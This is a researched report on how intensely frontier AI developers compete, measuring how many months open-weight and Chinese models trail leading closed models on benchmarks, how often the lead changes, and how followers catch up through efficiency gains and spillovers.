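# How competitive frontier AI development is, and how fast followers affect investment, release and safety

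## The claim about AI competition and how it can be tested

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier developer is a company whose best model is, or is close to, the most capable available. Few companies qualify, and a rival often matches a new model within months. Some leaders of these companies call the competition the fiercest in the history of the technology industry. Whether they are right matters because pressure from rivals affects what investors will fund, how early a company releases a model and how much it spends on making that model safe.

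### How developers build and sell models

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights while processing text, images and other data, which takes months for the largest models. Running the model, also called serving it, means using the finished weights to answer a request. Training is mostly an upfront cost, while running the model adds a small cost for each answer. Developers often charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

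Both activities need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, test and run models. On the podcast 20VC in April 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and led it inside Google until August 2026, gave two reasons for wanting more compute, according to an automatic transcript from Versolexis. Larger models need more of it, and so do experiments, because a new idea may fail in the main system if researchers haven't tried it at a reasonable scale. Serving customers uses the same supply, and in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis spoke of having to "balance serving with training".

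Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Benchmarks can show when one model catches up with another, though a developer can also tune a model to a well-known test. Models also differ in how people can access them. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through an app or a paid connection. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Executives often call open-weight models "open source".

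In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) divides seven American developers into those that started as AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and those that had other businesses first (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). Gul considers Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) the main competitors at the frontier.

China has dozens of developers, and many of them publish open weights. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Other developers include Moonshot AI, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax, as well as the larger technology companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime. Newer ones include the electronics maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

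### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from the first episode of CNBC's podcast The Tech Download, which Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) dates to 15 January 2026. According to telecomlive's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabis says*, Hassabis said there that many executives with "20, 30 years" in technology had called this "the most intense environment they've ever seen, perhaps ever in the technology industry". The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* attributes the same words to veteran employees and places them in the 20VC interview. The Versolexis transcript of that interview does not contain them, so they more likely come from the CNBC podcast.

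In that version, Hassabis was repeating the opinion of people he did not name. He made the claim as his own in a conversation at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June. He said AI was "probably the most ferocious competitive environment", certainly in the technology industry and "maybe ever", and invited any historians in the room to correct him. He also described it to Fast Company Middle East as the "most voracious competition in tech history".

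Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a narrower claim, which covers only hiring and only the span of his own career. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that he told CNBC in August 2025, "Definitely this is the most intense talent market I have seen in my career." Hassabis made a similar claim in 2026, when he told Semafor that the job market was the most "ferociously competitive" in the industry's history.

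Altman and Hassabis both compete in the market they describe, which gives them a close view of it but also a reason to describe it in a particular way. Altman was losing staff to Meta when he spoke, and he complained in the same interview that some companies were chasing "a few shiny names". Right after his Stanford remark, Hassabis argued for government involvement because, he said, companies in such a race cannot easily slow down alone. Neither motive makes the claim false. But Hassabis also said that it "feels unbelievably intense being in the middle of it", and that feeling is hard to compare with what people felt in other industries. A career of 20 or 30 years also goes back no further than the mid-1990s.

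A claim that competition is the most intense ever should also specify dates, because conditions change within a year. In August 2026, the technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the frontier to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler conceded that there was no formal agreement to slow down.

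### Five measures of competitive intensity

Competitive intensity is how strongly rivals constrain a firm. Outsiders can observe five things that bear on it: how long rivals take to catch up, how often the leader changes, prices and margins, bidding for inputs, and entry and exit. This evidence could show that competition in AI is strong. Showing that AI is the most competitive industry ever would also require evidence that its competition is more intense than other industries' was at its peak.

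**Catch-up lag** is the time between a leader reaching a capability level and a rival matching it. A short lag gives the leader little time before it faces a comparable product. Lags of months, rather than the years followers needed in earlier industries, would support the claim if they did not lengthen as models grew more expensive. Hassabis has given evidence on both sides. In an interview on 20VC, he put the open-source community about six months behind, but also said that the three or four leading labs were starting to pull away because their coding and mathematics tools help them build the next generation. If so, those labs face less pressure from outside the group, though not necessarily from each other.

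**Changes of leader** show whether a company that gains a lead can keep it. *이대로는 안 된다"⋯AI 경쟁 격화에 다급해진 구글, 딥마인드 '본사 통제' 강화* (설, 2026) reported that observers put Google ahead of its rivals for a time after it released Gemini 3 in 2025. By August 2026, its best-placed model was joint eleventh on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The index ranks models, and a leading company may have several, so this did not make Google the eleventh-best company. *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도* (이, 2026) reported that at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, declared the company back in the leading group, though this was his own claim and not a measurement. The superlative would be supported if the lead changed hands several times a year on several independent benchmarks and customers moved with it.

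**Prices and margins** come closest to what economists usually mean by competition. For the superlative to hold, prices must fall towards the cost of running the models, for the best models as well as the older ones. Running costs also fall as chips and software improve, so the margin between price and cost is better evidence than falling prices alone. Losses can mislead too. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), but a company can lose that much because rivals have forced its prices down or because it is spending ahead of future sales, and only the first indicates intense competition. Altman's sales pitch in July 2026 does suggest some pressure. In a CNBC interview transcript (2026), he presented the new model GPT-5.6 Sol as 54 percent more efficient in its use of tokens on coding tasks, and said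 that every business customer was now thinking about what it spends on AI.

**Bidding for inputs** means bidding for researchers and compute. Companies that expect a large prize for being first pass part of it on to whoever can help them get there. Pay offers have reached sums that no earlier technology company is known to have paid an employee. But Altman thought that many thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, could do this kind of work, so the highest offers may reflect a contest for a few famous researchers more than a general shortage. For Altman's claim to hold here, high pay would have to extend well beyond those researchers, and chip buyers would also have to be outbidding each other.

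**Entry and exit** show whether newcomers can reach the market and whether companies that fall behind have to leave it. Entry is easy to find. Gul reports that Meituan joined the race only in June 2026 with its LongCat 2.0 model, which reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of that month. Customers there can switch models easily, so its rankings probably change faster than the wider market. People also leave established companies to start new ones. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues left in August 2026 to start a company in which Google will invest. Exit is the harder test. Hassabis called the race "pretty life or death" for the companies in it, and if that is literally true, we should see some of them close, sell themselves or stop training frontier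 models. If many companies enter and hardly any leave, that would suggest investors are still protecting the weaker ones.

The five may give different results. For example, if pay were extreme but margins were comfortable, that would confirm Altman's remark about talent but leave Hassabis's broader one unproved.

### What intensity is often confused with

The number of firms in a market is a poor guide to how hard they compete. Two petrol stations on the same road can push each other's prices down to cost, while fifty dentists in a city may hardly affect one another. So neither the small number of firms at the AI frontier nor the dozens of Chinese developers can show whether Hassabis is right. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) separates the number of firms from the intensity of competition by sketching four possible futures for the AI market. In one, models become interchangeable like crude oil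 but remain so expensive to produce that only giant companies can sell them, and those few sellers compete fiercely on price. In another, many firms can afford to take part, but each holds its own niche and they seldom compete directly. Gahntz regards the structure of the market as unsettled.

A firm can invest heavily even without rivals. AT&T held a near-monopoly on American telephone service for most of the twentieth century and paid for Bell Laboratories, where physicists invented the transistor. In AI, part of the spending on data centres serves existing customers, and a company would need that capacity even if it had no competitors.

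Technical progress can also be rapid without commercial competition. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, whereas half a century of laboratory work had established about 150,000. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the company then gave the results away. It had no customers to lose to a rival. Rapid improvement in language models is therefore weak evidence of intense competition, although competition may well be one of its causes.

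### Why anyone pays for the frontier

A fast follower is a company that matches a leader's capability soon after the leader shows it, usually at lower cost. The same company can lead at one time and follow at another, as Google has done within a year. According to the Stellar Moments account of the CNBC episode, Hassabis said that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in the same interview he saw Chinese models as months behind rather than years, as they had been before.

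Taken together, these remarks make the leaders' spending seem hard to justify. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop, and after six months a follower matches it and drives the price down to the cost of running it. To recover its money, the leader must earn $500 million a month above running costs during those six months. If it earns less, it would have done better to wait and copy someone else, but if every company waited, there would be no model to copy. The follower could not recover its development costs at that price either, even if they were much lower than the leader's.

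Yet companies keep paying. Altman explained this in the July interview with CNBC by saying that Chinese open models were "getting very good" but that people "really want the best models in the world". Revenue figures are consistent with this. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to *Leading AI companies*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. But the gap could also have other causes, such as lower prices in China or foreign customers' reluctance to buy there, so it does not show how much a lead of a few months is worth. Hassabis's explanation was that existing ideas are running out and that labs able to invent new ones will gain a growing advantage. In effect, he predicts that copying will get slower, which is in tension with his description of competition as unprecedented.

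The answer also matters for safety. Hassabis described the labs as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by going ahead even though all would be better off if everyone held back. A lab that takes longer to make a model safe gives an advantage to one that does not. The size of that advantage depends on how rivals catch up. If they are working independently towards the same capability, each month of extra testing shortens the leader's time alone in the market by a month, which is a sixth of a six-month lead. If they can only begin copying once the model is public, a month's delay also delays the copy by a month, so the lead stays the same length.

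## Measurements of how long rivals take to catch up

Most analysts who measure how long rivals take to catch up compare open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the best closed ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far fast followers trail the leaders. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to ten. Much of that variation comes from differences in which tests analysts use and how they calculate the lag.

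### From scores to months

In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later, scores 158. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
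2. List the best score that any model had reached on each earlier date.
3. Find the most recent date on which the best model was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
4. Count the days since that date, and average the result over the whole period.

China's Moonshot AI, for example, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored less than that in August 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5. If we simply compare the scores, Kimi K2.6 arrived 153 days after the leaders had passed its level. With no better open-weight model in the meantime, the same comparison would give 191 days on 28 May. The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, and then it drops. An average over many days is therefore usually longer than the lag on the day of a release.

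The word "significantly" in step 3 allows for uncertainty in the scores, which are estimates. The range for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch AI repeatedly drew new sets of benchmark results at random from the real ones and recalculated every model's score each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of these draws. This threshold is generous to followers, because a model can count as having caught up when it is probably still behind.

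Under that rule, the average lag was four months. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The models and tests were the same, so the extra two months come entirely from how Epoch AI treated uncertainty. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

### Looking back and looking ahead

These figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower may take more or less time than that to reach the leader's current level.

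Suppose a leader stands at 154 points and gains 1 point a month, while a follower stands at 150 and gains 0.8. The leader was at 150 four months ago, so the follower's backward-looking lag is four months. Its forward-looking lag, the time it needs to reach 154, is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 months. The backward-looking lag is the gap divided by the leader's speed, while the forward-looking lag uses the follower's speed. By the time this follower reaches 154, the leader will be at 159, and the backward-looking lag will have grown to five months.

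If followers improve faster than leaders, the forward-looking lag is the shorter one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an example using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete about half the time. Task length is the time a human would need. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they needed about 4.4 months to gain their advantage. It doubles every 3.9 months for open models, so if they keep that pace, they will reach the closed models' present level in just over three months.

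A company deciding whether to pay for a new model needs the forward-looking figure, because it is the time the company will have the capability to itself. Nobody can observe that figure until a follower catches up, so dating each lag by the leader's release makes recent lags look short, however fast followers are moving. For example, a closed model released three months ago can only supply a lag of three months or less, because any longer lead has not ended yet. Most of the studies below avoid this problem by dating each lag by the follower's release.

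### How far behind open-weight models are

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026). For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

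On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI published the weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Although it had been out for only two days, it was 177 days behind the leading American models, about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

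Raschka's figures for earlier models show no steady trend. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 (2026) was 95 days behind.

Open models appear to lag much further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot see. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, put open models four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. It set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The estimates are based on about 110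 such crossings.

The difference is most likely due to tuning. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also train a model on very similar tasks. Epoch AI says its own figure of four months may be too short for this reason. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. But he calls their models strong and rejects the idea that tuning alone explains their scores.

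Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 came third, behind both models, on an outside index from Artificial Analysis.

Private tests also have faults, some of which make the lag look too long. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to protect their questions, and a faulty set-up there can lower the score. OpenAI's access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, may have helped its models cross thresholds early. Still, private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

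Experienced users report a similar difference. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks capture poorly. If that is right, a follower can match a leader's score before it matches the leader's usefulness.

### Skills with longer lags

Followers can be further behind in some areas than their average lag across many subjects. In September 2026, the best model score on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly had reached 80%, up from 28% ten months earlier. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on this test, according to Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models*, which is three months more than the group's general average from May. However, the test uses only 60 photos from three pieces of furniture.

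Cybersecurity matters more, because once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models in October 2026 on a version of the Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier.

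The UK government's AI Security Institute had reported a slightly shorter lag in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test that the institute ran. One consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before.

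The other kind is a simulated network that the model must break into by itself. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a cheaper Claude model of about the same age. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going. If the cause is planning, followers would also be further behind on long tasks in other fields.

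A lag in months may also make a follower seem closer than it is, because progress is faster in some months than in others. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later at the level of February's models. It was only four months behind, but progress in those months was unusually fast. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

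### Whether the gap is shrinking

The strongest case for a shrinking gap between open and closed models comes from Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that every benchmark is relevant only for a time, because models eventually score close to the maximum and developers lose interest. So they divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and timed how long open models took to pass the first important closed model of each era.

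- **Early scaling (2022 to 2024).** The tests were school mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Meta's Llama 2 began with 39.9 points against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. An open model, Llama 3.1 405B, passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024.
- **Reasoning (2024 to 2025).** OpenAI's o1-preview opened this era in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 began only 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
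- **Agentic (2025 onwards).** The tests are long tasks in software, research and office work. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. They explain this as a cycle in which a leader makes an advance and rivals then work out how it was done, partly through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

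Three eras are very few data points for a trend, and the result depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. With one choice the lag falls by almost half, from 8.5 months to 4.8, and with another it falls by less than a third, from 8.5 months to six. The method also measures the time taken to match the first model of an era, and the leaders may have improved on that model several times by then. For example, OpenAI had already released o3 when the updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview.

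Cloutier and colleagues found that the lag visible to outsiders fell, and longer safety testing by leading companies seems unlikely to explain this. Holding a model back before release does shorten the visible lag, but OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training, while the researchers estimate at most 114 days for Claude Fable 5. If delays have become shorter, the visible lag should have grown, other things being equal.

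A single index can also show a trend that a wider set of benchmarks does not. In June 2026, Dborin extended a line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since 2024, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026 (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). Dborin did not take this seriously, and repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks from the same firm. Their average lag had barely changed, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

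The early part of such a line is also unreliable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), another calculation from June 2026, used the same index and found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. The index consists of today's hard tests, so models from 2023 all score close to the bottom and their order is partly chance. This makes a trend that starts from those models noisy too.

Other studies find that the gap is growing. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has since widened on both public and private tests. Trends measured from that date therefore start at the smallest gap. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and its figure for early 2026 was four months. The corresponding gaps of 7 and 8 points cannot be safely compared, because the scale changed. OpenAI's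 o3 scored about 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.

In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and shrank to four to seven months in mid-2026. Barry's figure of six to seven months in October may mean that the lag has grown again, or only that the tests differ.

None of these studies shows followers falling years behind as models became more expensive, which would have been strong evidence against the claim of exceptional competition. They don't support a lag near zero either. The lag on private tests has widened since early 2025, though only by months. This is the best evidence that the leaders have extended their lead, as Hassabis said they were starting to.

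### Changes of leader among the closed developers

Competition among the leading companies themselves is much closer. The release dates and scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show first place passing from one company to another at least four times in under ten months:

| Date | New leader | Company | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 103 |
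| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 70 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 84, to the end of the data |

The last column shows the number of days until another company took the lead, so a company's lead continues through any improved models it released in the meantime. Google's two leads lasted 23 and 14 days.

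Most of these leads were also very small. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by more than three points, but the other three changes involved margins of about one point or less. The uncertainty range for each model's score is more than ten points wide. Some of that uncertainty affects all models alike and does not change their order, but we still can't be sure that the lead changed hands each time. For much of this period, it's safer to say that OpenAI and Google were level.

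The other large companies were not far behind. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, reached a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had passed 62 days earlier. Anthropic was about even with OpenAI in February, and its Claude Opus 4.7 was 56 days behind Google's best score when it came out in April. On the same strict comparison of scores, open-weight models were six months behind on average, so a leading company's closest rival is usually another leading company.

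The lead has changed again since. By 17 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the strongest closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to yaroslavvb. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Capabilities Index. Google was closer to the top than at any time since February, with Gemini 4 Argon scoring 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. By 11 November, Anthropic led alone with Claude Fable 5.2, which had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Three companies had therefore led the index, alone or jointly, within a year.

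All these dates are release dates, and a company may have a better model that it has not released. The 114-day estimate for Fable 5 rests on the assumption that Anthropic finished training the underlying model, Mythos, in mid-February 2026. If so, Anthropic already had that model while Google and OpenAI were trading first place in the public ranking. That ranking matters to customers, who can only buy released models, but it is a poorer guide to which company is ahead in research.

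### A crowded frontier with lasting differences

Companies' products can be close in overall quality and still be quite different. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) examined both the closeness and the differences in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, a paper from November. They began with a mathematical model in which each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as coding and mathematics. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating each rival in a direct comparison, minus the cost of the investment.

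In that model, developers whose investment produces similar results can end up with similar strengths. If one can improve coding cheaply and another can improve writing cheaply, they may specialise. Overall quality converges when extra investment brings smaller and smaller gains and developers that are behind in a skill still have room to improve it. Convergence is not guaranteed, because one developer may keep investing much more than the others.

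The paper then analyses data from LM Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points higher than another wins about 64% of the time. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gaps to the 20th and 50th shrank by 61% and 66%. The models closing the gap could all come from the same few companies, so Raman and colleagues also counted developers, and found 2.4 times as many within 100 points of the leader. But a narrower gap in points need not mean a shorter lag in months. If the leader's rating also rises half as fast as before, a follower with half the gap is still as many months behind. Voters may also find it harder to choose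 between two very good answers, which would bring the ratings together even if one model remained better at difficult work.

Developers tended to improve most where they were furthest behind. For every 10 extra points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 extra points there. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Some catching up would appear by chance, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a more normal one, but the authors found measurement noise alone did not explain the relationship.

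Usage also became less concentrated. On the OpenRouter marketplace, the effective number of developers grew 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure gives large developers more weight, so many tiny ones barely raise it. Ratings narrowed at the same time, but the paper does not claim that one change caused the other.

Some differences between developers have lasted. Raman and colleagues checked whether each developer's best model did better or worse in a category than expected, given the model's overall strength and how high models generally score in that category. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above the expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere, a Canadian company, was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in the general English category. Such runs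 are more likely because a developer's best model often stays the same from one quarter to the next.

Google's and Meta's models were both strong in creative writing and long conversations but relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models belonged to a different group. A customer who wants help with programming may therefore have fewer close substitutes than the overall ratings suggest. But the differences, which grew at first, have since shrunk, so the models may be becoming more interchangeable.

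## How followers catch up and what it costs them

Followers stay within months of the leaders while spending far less on compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The article considers three ways to make up for this gap: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Followers also benefit because reaching a given capability takes less compute each year.

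Gains in training efficiency help the leaders just as much as the followers. If everyone can train twice as efficiently, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold. But these gains let a follower build today what the leader built some time ago, even if the follower copies nothing. To catch up sooner, a follower needs efficiency gains that the leader does not also get.

### The falling compute needed for a given capability

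By a common estimate, the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed over 200 test results from that period.

Suppose, for illustration, that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and wants to match the model the leader has just released.

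1. The compute needed must fall to a tenth, which takes about 3.3 halvings. At eight months each, that is about 27 months.
2. If the follower's own compute also quadruples every year, the two trends together multiply what it can do by about 1.22 a month. It then catches up in about 11 months.
3. In four months, the two trends multiply what it can do by only 2.2. A follower that catches up that quickly must have found a further saving of 10 ÷ 2.2, or about 4.5 times, by copying or by using better methods than the trend provides.

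The answer depends on how fast the trend is. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling cost of running open models to estimate a rate of about threefold a year, close to the eight-month figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several times a year, possibly ten or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, about sixtyfold. The table repeats the example for each rate.

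| Fall in compute needed | Months to catch up with fixed compute | Months if compute quadruples yearly | Further saving needed for a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 14 months | 47 | 14 | 5.2 times |
| Half every 8 months | 27 | 11 | 4.5 times |
| Half every 5 months | 17 | 9 | 3.6 times |
| Tenfold a year | 12 | 7 | 2.9 times |
| Sixtyfold a year | 7 | 5 | 1.6 times |

MIRI's sixtyfold rate probably already includes some savings from copying. It is based on the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far, and some of those may have learned from stronger models, whose training compute is left out. The last row therefore doesn't show that copying is unimportant.

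The further saving also depends on the length of the lag. With a lag of six months, Epoch AI's figure on its stricter count, the saving is about threefold. With the eight to ten months found on private tests, it is between 1.3-fold and twofold, which leaves little for copying to explain.

The example uses each company's total compute, but a follower can put a larger share of its compute into a single model. It also assumes that the follower learns about better methods for free, and it leaves out the leader's growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The leader's growth doesn't affect how long the follower needs to match today's model, but a follower that grows more slowly will start further behind on the next one.

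A company with less compute may gain less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some improvements raise efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. For runs of 10<sup>16</sup> calculations, the total efficiency gain may have been only twentyfold. But modern followers use much larger training runs, so a tenfold difference in compute between companies probably matters less than this comparison suggests.

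DeepSeek-R1 is a rough real-world example. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek-R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it would fall by a factor of only about 1.5 in that time, which leaves a factor of almost seven unexplained. However, the estimate for o1 assumes that most of its compute went into GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Counting from then leaves a factor of about five unexplained.

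### The follower's own research

A follower that is short of compute has a strong reason to use it efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, which reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. Epoch AI suggests that followers may also be more willing to try risky ideas, because a failed training run costs them much less than it costs a leader.

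Moonshot AI said that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. One change reduced the memory and computation needed for long inputs, and another let each layer of the model draw selectively on earlier layers. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, a year before Kimi K3. If Moonshot AI was comparing those two, its gain was slightly below the 2.8 times a year that an eight-month halving implies. Its own research would then have kept it roughly level with the trend but not closed the gap.

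Many of the best-known advances came from companies with plenty of compute. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, reasoning models, and the scaling laws that predict how much a larger model will improve. Epoch AI therefore thinks leaders will probably innovate faster than followers.

### What followers learn from leaders

A spillover is knowledge that rivals gain without paying the full cost of discovering it. It can spread through published papers, gossip and researchers who change employers. Simply knowing that something can be done may also help, because companies put more effort into an approach once someone has shown that it works. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others broke soon after the first person did.

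An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system, within seven months of its release and before DeepMind had published the full method. The team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or the training methods. Its system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, and training it took only 64 chips for four weeks. DeepSeek-R1 took nearly 3,000 times as much compute as RoseTTAFold, so a small team that understood a frontier language model still couldn't afford to train one.

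Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, spread quickly among larger developers. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several other labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI heard a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the approach within about two weeks. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, understanding the idea took only a small part of the time before release.

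Even a follower that understood a new model immediately would need time to train its own, perhaps three months in Epoch AI's example. That delay may be getting shorter. In Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre says that much of the progress now comes after the main training run, so developers can improve an existing model without starting again.

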